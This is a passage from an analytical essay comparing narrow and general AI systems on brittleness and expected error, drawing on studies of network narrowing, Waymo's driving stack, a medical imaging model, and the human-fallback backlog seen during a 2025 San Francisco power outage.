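Premise 2 is a reason to prefer the bottom row. The worry about losing control mostly concerns the general agent, so someone can accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion.

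### Are narrow systems brittle by structure?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that narrow systems are brittle. Kriuk defines a system as narrow if a person has to change it whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. Someone has to notice new kinds of input, retrain the model when the task changes, and analyse attacks. Kriuk calls brittleness the "structural consequence" of leaving this work to people.

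This argument gives little support to general models. Kriuk counts most foundation models as narrow too, because people still adapt them to new situations by writing prompts or fine-tuning them. Kriuk allows that a larger model may be brittle in fewer places, or less visibly, but considers it brittle for the same reason. By contrast, a program that solves one family of equations and chooses its own settings is adaptive, even though it can do nothing else.

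Kriuk's remedy is for systems to adjust themselves, and the book proposes an index of how far they do:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. A system that needs 10 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The index does not measure performance on unfamiliar inputs separately, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness.

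Self-adjustment also has a safety drawback, which Kriuk acknowledges. Regulators can measure and limit the error rate of a fixed system on a defined range of inputs, and engineers can test the system before connecting it to anything else. A system that changes itself may stop behaving as it did in those tests.

An experiment by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, gives premise 3 some support. They see safety advantages in narrow systems, such as fewer dangerous capabilities, but found that a network sometimes needs broader training to learn a narrow skill. Their networks received strings that included 64 random bits. Each of four simple tasks had its own set of four positions, and a network had to tell whether the number of 1s in them was odd or even. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

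Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained only on the hard task learned it, although they saw up to five times as many examples of it. This is probably because the simple tasks break the problem into steps. Each simple task depends on 4 of 64 positions, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways, while the hard task depends on 16, which can be chosen in about 490 trillion ways. A network that has found only 15 of the 16 still does no better than guessing. But one that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine their four answers to solve the hard one.

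The researchers call this task fairly contrived, and the training that helped was much narrower than web-scale pretraining. The experiment also tested whether networks could learn a task at all, with no change in the kind of input. As a counterexample, Michaud and colleagues say that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Aguirre partly disagrees, arguing that cars need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for such a dangerous task. Both may be right if a car can handle ordinary traffic without that knowledge but needs it for very rare events.

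### An expected-error calculation

Whether a general system makes fewer errors than a specialist depends on how often each meets unfamiliar inputs and how many of the resulting errors someone catches. Let s be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, e_in and e_out the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and d the share of errors on unfamiliar inputs that the system or its operators catch and hand over. Then

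expected error = (1 − s) · e_in + s · e_out · (1 − d)

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a specialist gets 1% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones wrong, while a generalist gets 3% and 20% wrong. If nobody catches any errors, the two do equally well when

0.01(1 − s) + 0.40s = 0.03(1 − s) + 0.20s

which gives s = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The specialist makes fewer errors if unfamiliar inputs are rarer than this, and the generalist if they are more common. The next table adds different rates of catching errors.

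| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors caught, specialist | Errors caught, generalist | Remaining errors, specialist | Remaining errors, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.95% | 3.85% |
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 1.35% | 3.55% |
| 5% | 30% | 80% | 2.35% | 3.05% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 8.80% | 6.40% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 2.40% | 5.20% |
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 6.40% | 3.20% |

When 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the specialist does better in every row. When 20% are unfamiliar, the result depends on which system's errors are easier to catch. If operators catch 30% of the generalist's errors, they need to catch more than 45% of the specialist's for the specialist to do better.

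Whether a specialist's errors or a general model's would be easier to catch is unclear. A specialist with an exact check on its inputs could do very well, but many classifiers are confident when they are wrong, and broad pretraining seems to help models detect unfamiliar text. But a general model may produce a plausible answer where a specialist would fail visibly. The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* argues that letting a general system improvise in situations people don't yet understand is itself a serious risk. In the formula, a general system might have a lower e_out but also a lower d.

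Catching errors also creates work for whoever receives the flagged cases. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar and 80% of errors are caught, the specialist hands off 6.4% of all cases, plus any false alarms. The formula assumes that the recipient gets these cases right.

Operators can instead reduce s by keeping a system within its operating envelope, the stated range of inputs and conditions for which it has been tested and approved. A delivery robot might work only on certain streets in dry weather. The restriction helps only if the operator notices when conditions leave that range. Someone else also has to make the deliveries when it rains.

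Giving errors different weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, nobody catches any errors, and an error on an unfamiliar input does ten times as much harm as one on a familiar input. The specialist's weighted total is 0.95 + 20 = 20.95 and the generalist's is 2.85 + 10 = 12.85, so the generalist is now better. But a generalist's errors may be more harmful because it can do more. With 20% unfamiliar inputs and no errors caught, its errors would need to be only 37.5% more harmful on average than the specialist's to cancel its advantage.

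Rare disasters could outweigh all of this. Bengio and colleagues stress that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, the generalist does 0.024 units less harm per case than the specialist in the row with 20% unfamiliar inputs and nothing caught. If the generalist can also fail in a way that does 100,000 units of harm, and the specialist can't, one such failure in about 4.2 million cases would cancel that advantage. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, testers would need about 12.5 million representative cases with no such failure. Researchers usually test ImageNet models on its 50,000 validation images, and even a very large gain on a test of that size wouldn't settle premise 4.

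### Training a specialist on more varied data

Developers can give a specialist trained on a small dataset more varied examples instead of replacing it with a general agent. This option weakens premise 3. Where real examples are scarce, a general model can generate synthetic ones. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general model that generates interactive 3D environments. The simulator can produce camera and laser-scanner data for events that Waymo's cars almost never record, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. A developer can use such a simulator to prepare a driving system for rare events without letting the general model control a car.

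The new danger is that the simulator may be wrong. If its elephants always walked slowly, a driving system could learn to rely on that, and tests in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

### Broad pretraining with narrow outputs and permissions

A developer can also start with a broadly pretrained model and restrict what it does. This weakens premise 3 if "narrower" includes systems with narrower powers. It also makes premise 4 harder to defend, because if a restricted system keeps most of the robustness, there is less reason to accept the risks of a general agent.

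Waymo's driving system combines general and narrow training. One component combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. Another, trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, interprets complicated scenes. Waymo (2026) still described this division in August, which suggests that the company finds it useful, but it did not report how much the general knowledge improves safety. Aguirre suggests a similar compromise in which developers spend half of a fixed computing budget on general pretraining and half on a narrow range of tasks.

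Fine-tuning a general model can remove much of its robustness, as it did with CLIP. The narrowed model may also keep abilities that its developers meant to remove. Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow a network by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. Even after they deleted as many as they could, a little extra training often restored part of an unwanted skill. The removal was more thorough when they added a training penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. In tentative comparisons, deletion-based methods produced better small specialists than training from scratch.

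Restricting a model's permissions is therefore safer than relying on it to have lost a skill. But a permitted action can still be the wrong one, so even a model that controls only steering and brakes can cause a crash.

In *Super-Generalist*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a medical imaging model on two kinds of CT data: scans with radiologists' reports, which cover many diseases, and scans with outlined organs and tumours, which specialist models usually learn from. Across 54 abdominal diseases, the model's average AUC (the chance that it scores a random scan with a disease higher than a random scan without it) was 90.1%, compared with 84.9% for the best model trained without the outlines. Other models adapted to use both kinds of data scored 85.8% to 86.7%, so the extra labels don't explain the whole gain.

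This result weakens premise 3 only a little. The mixed model is much narrower than a general chatbot, but the study compared it with other medical models and mainly measured accuracy. The model also did well on a second collection of abdominal scans from a different population, but the researchers had trained a version on that collection too. The mixture also adds a new way to fail. The model uses its own predicted organ outlines to match parts of the scan with parts of the report, so an unusual organ could lead to a bad outline and then a wrong diagnosis.

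### A specialist with a fallback

The remaining option is to leave the specialist brittle and have a person or a general model take over difficult cases. This weakens premise 1, since an error caught in time causes no accident. Drexler suggests that a system could ask for advice when it expects people to care about a decision but is unsure whether they would approve. Alternatively, a general model such as Scientist AI could check the specialist's proposed actions, though Bengio and colleagues warn that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

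A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness of relying on people to help self-driving cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion.

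Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. During the outage, some robotaxis blocked others. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then need to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the support system treats each car separately.

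The expected-error formula leaves out this problem because it treats d as fixed. Suppose 20 staff can each answer 30 requests an hour, for a total of 600, and a fleet normally sends 200 an hour. If a blackout raises this to 1,000, the backlog grows by 400 every hour. After two hours, a new request has to wait 80 minutes. The blackout has increased the share of unfamiliar inputs and also reduced the share of errors that anyone can catch in time.

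A general model could answer many more requests at once than a team of people, but it would have to run inside each car to keep working when mobile networks fail. It might also make the same mistake as the specialist if both had learned from similar data.
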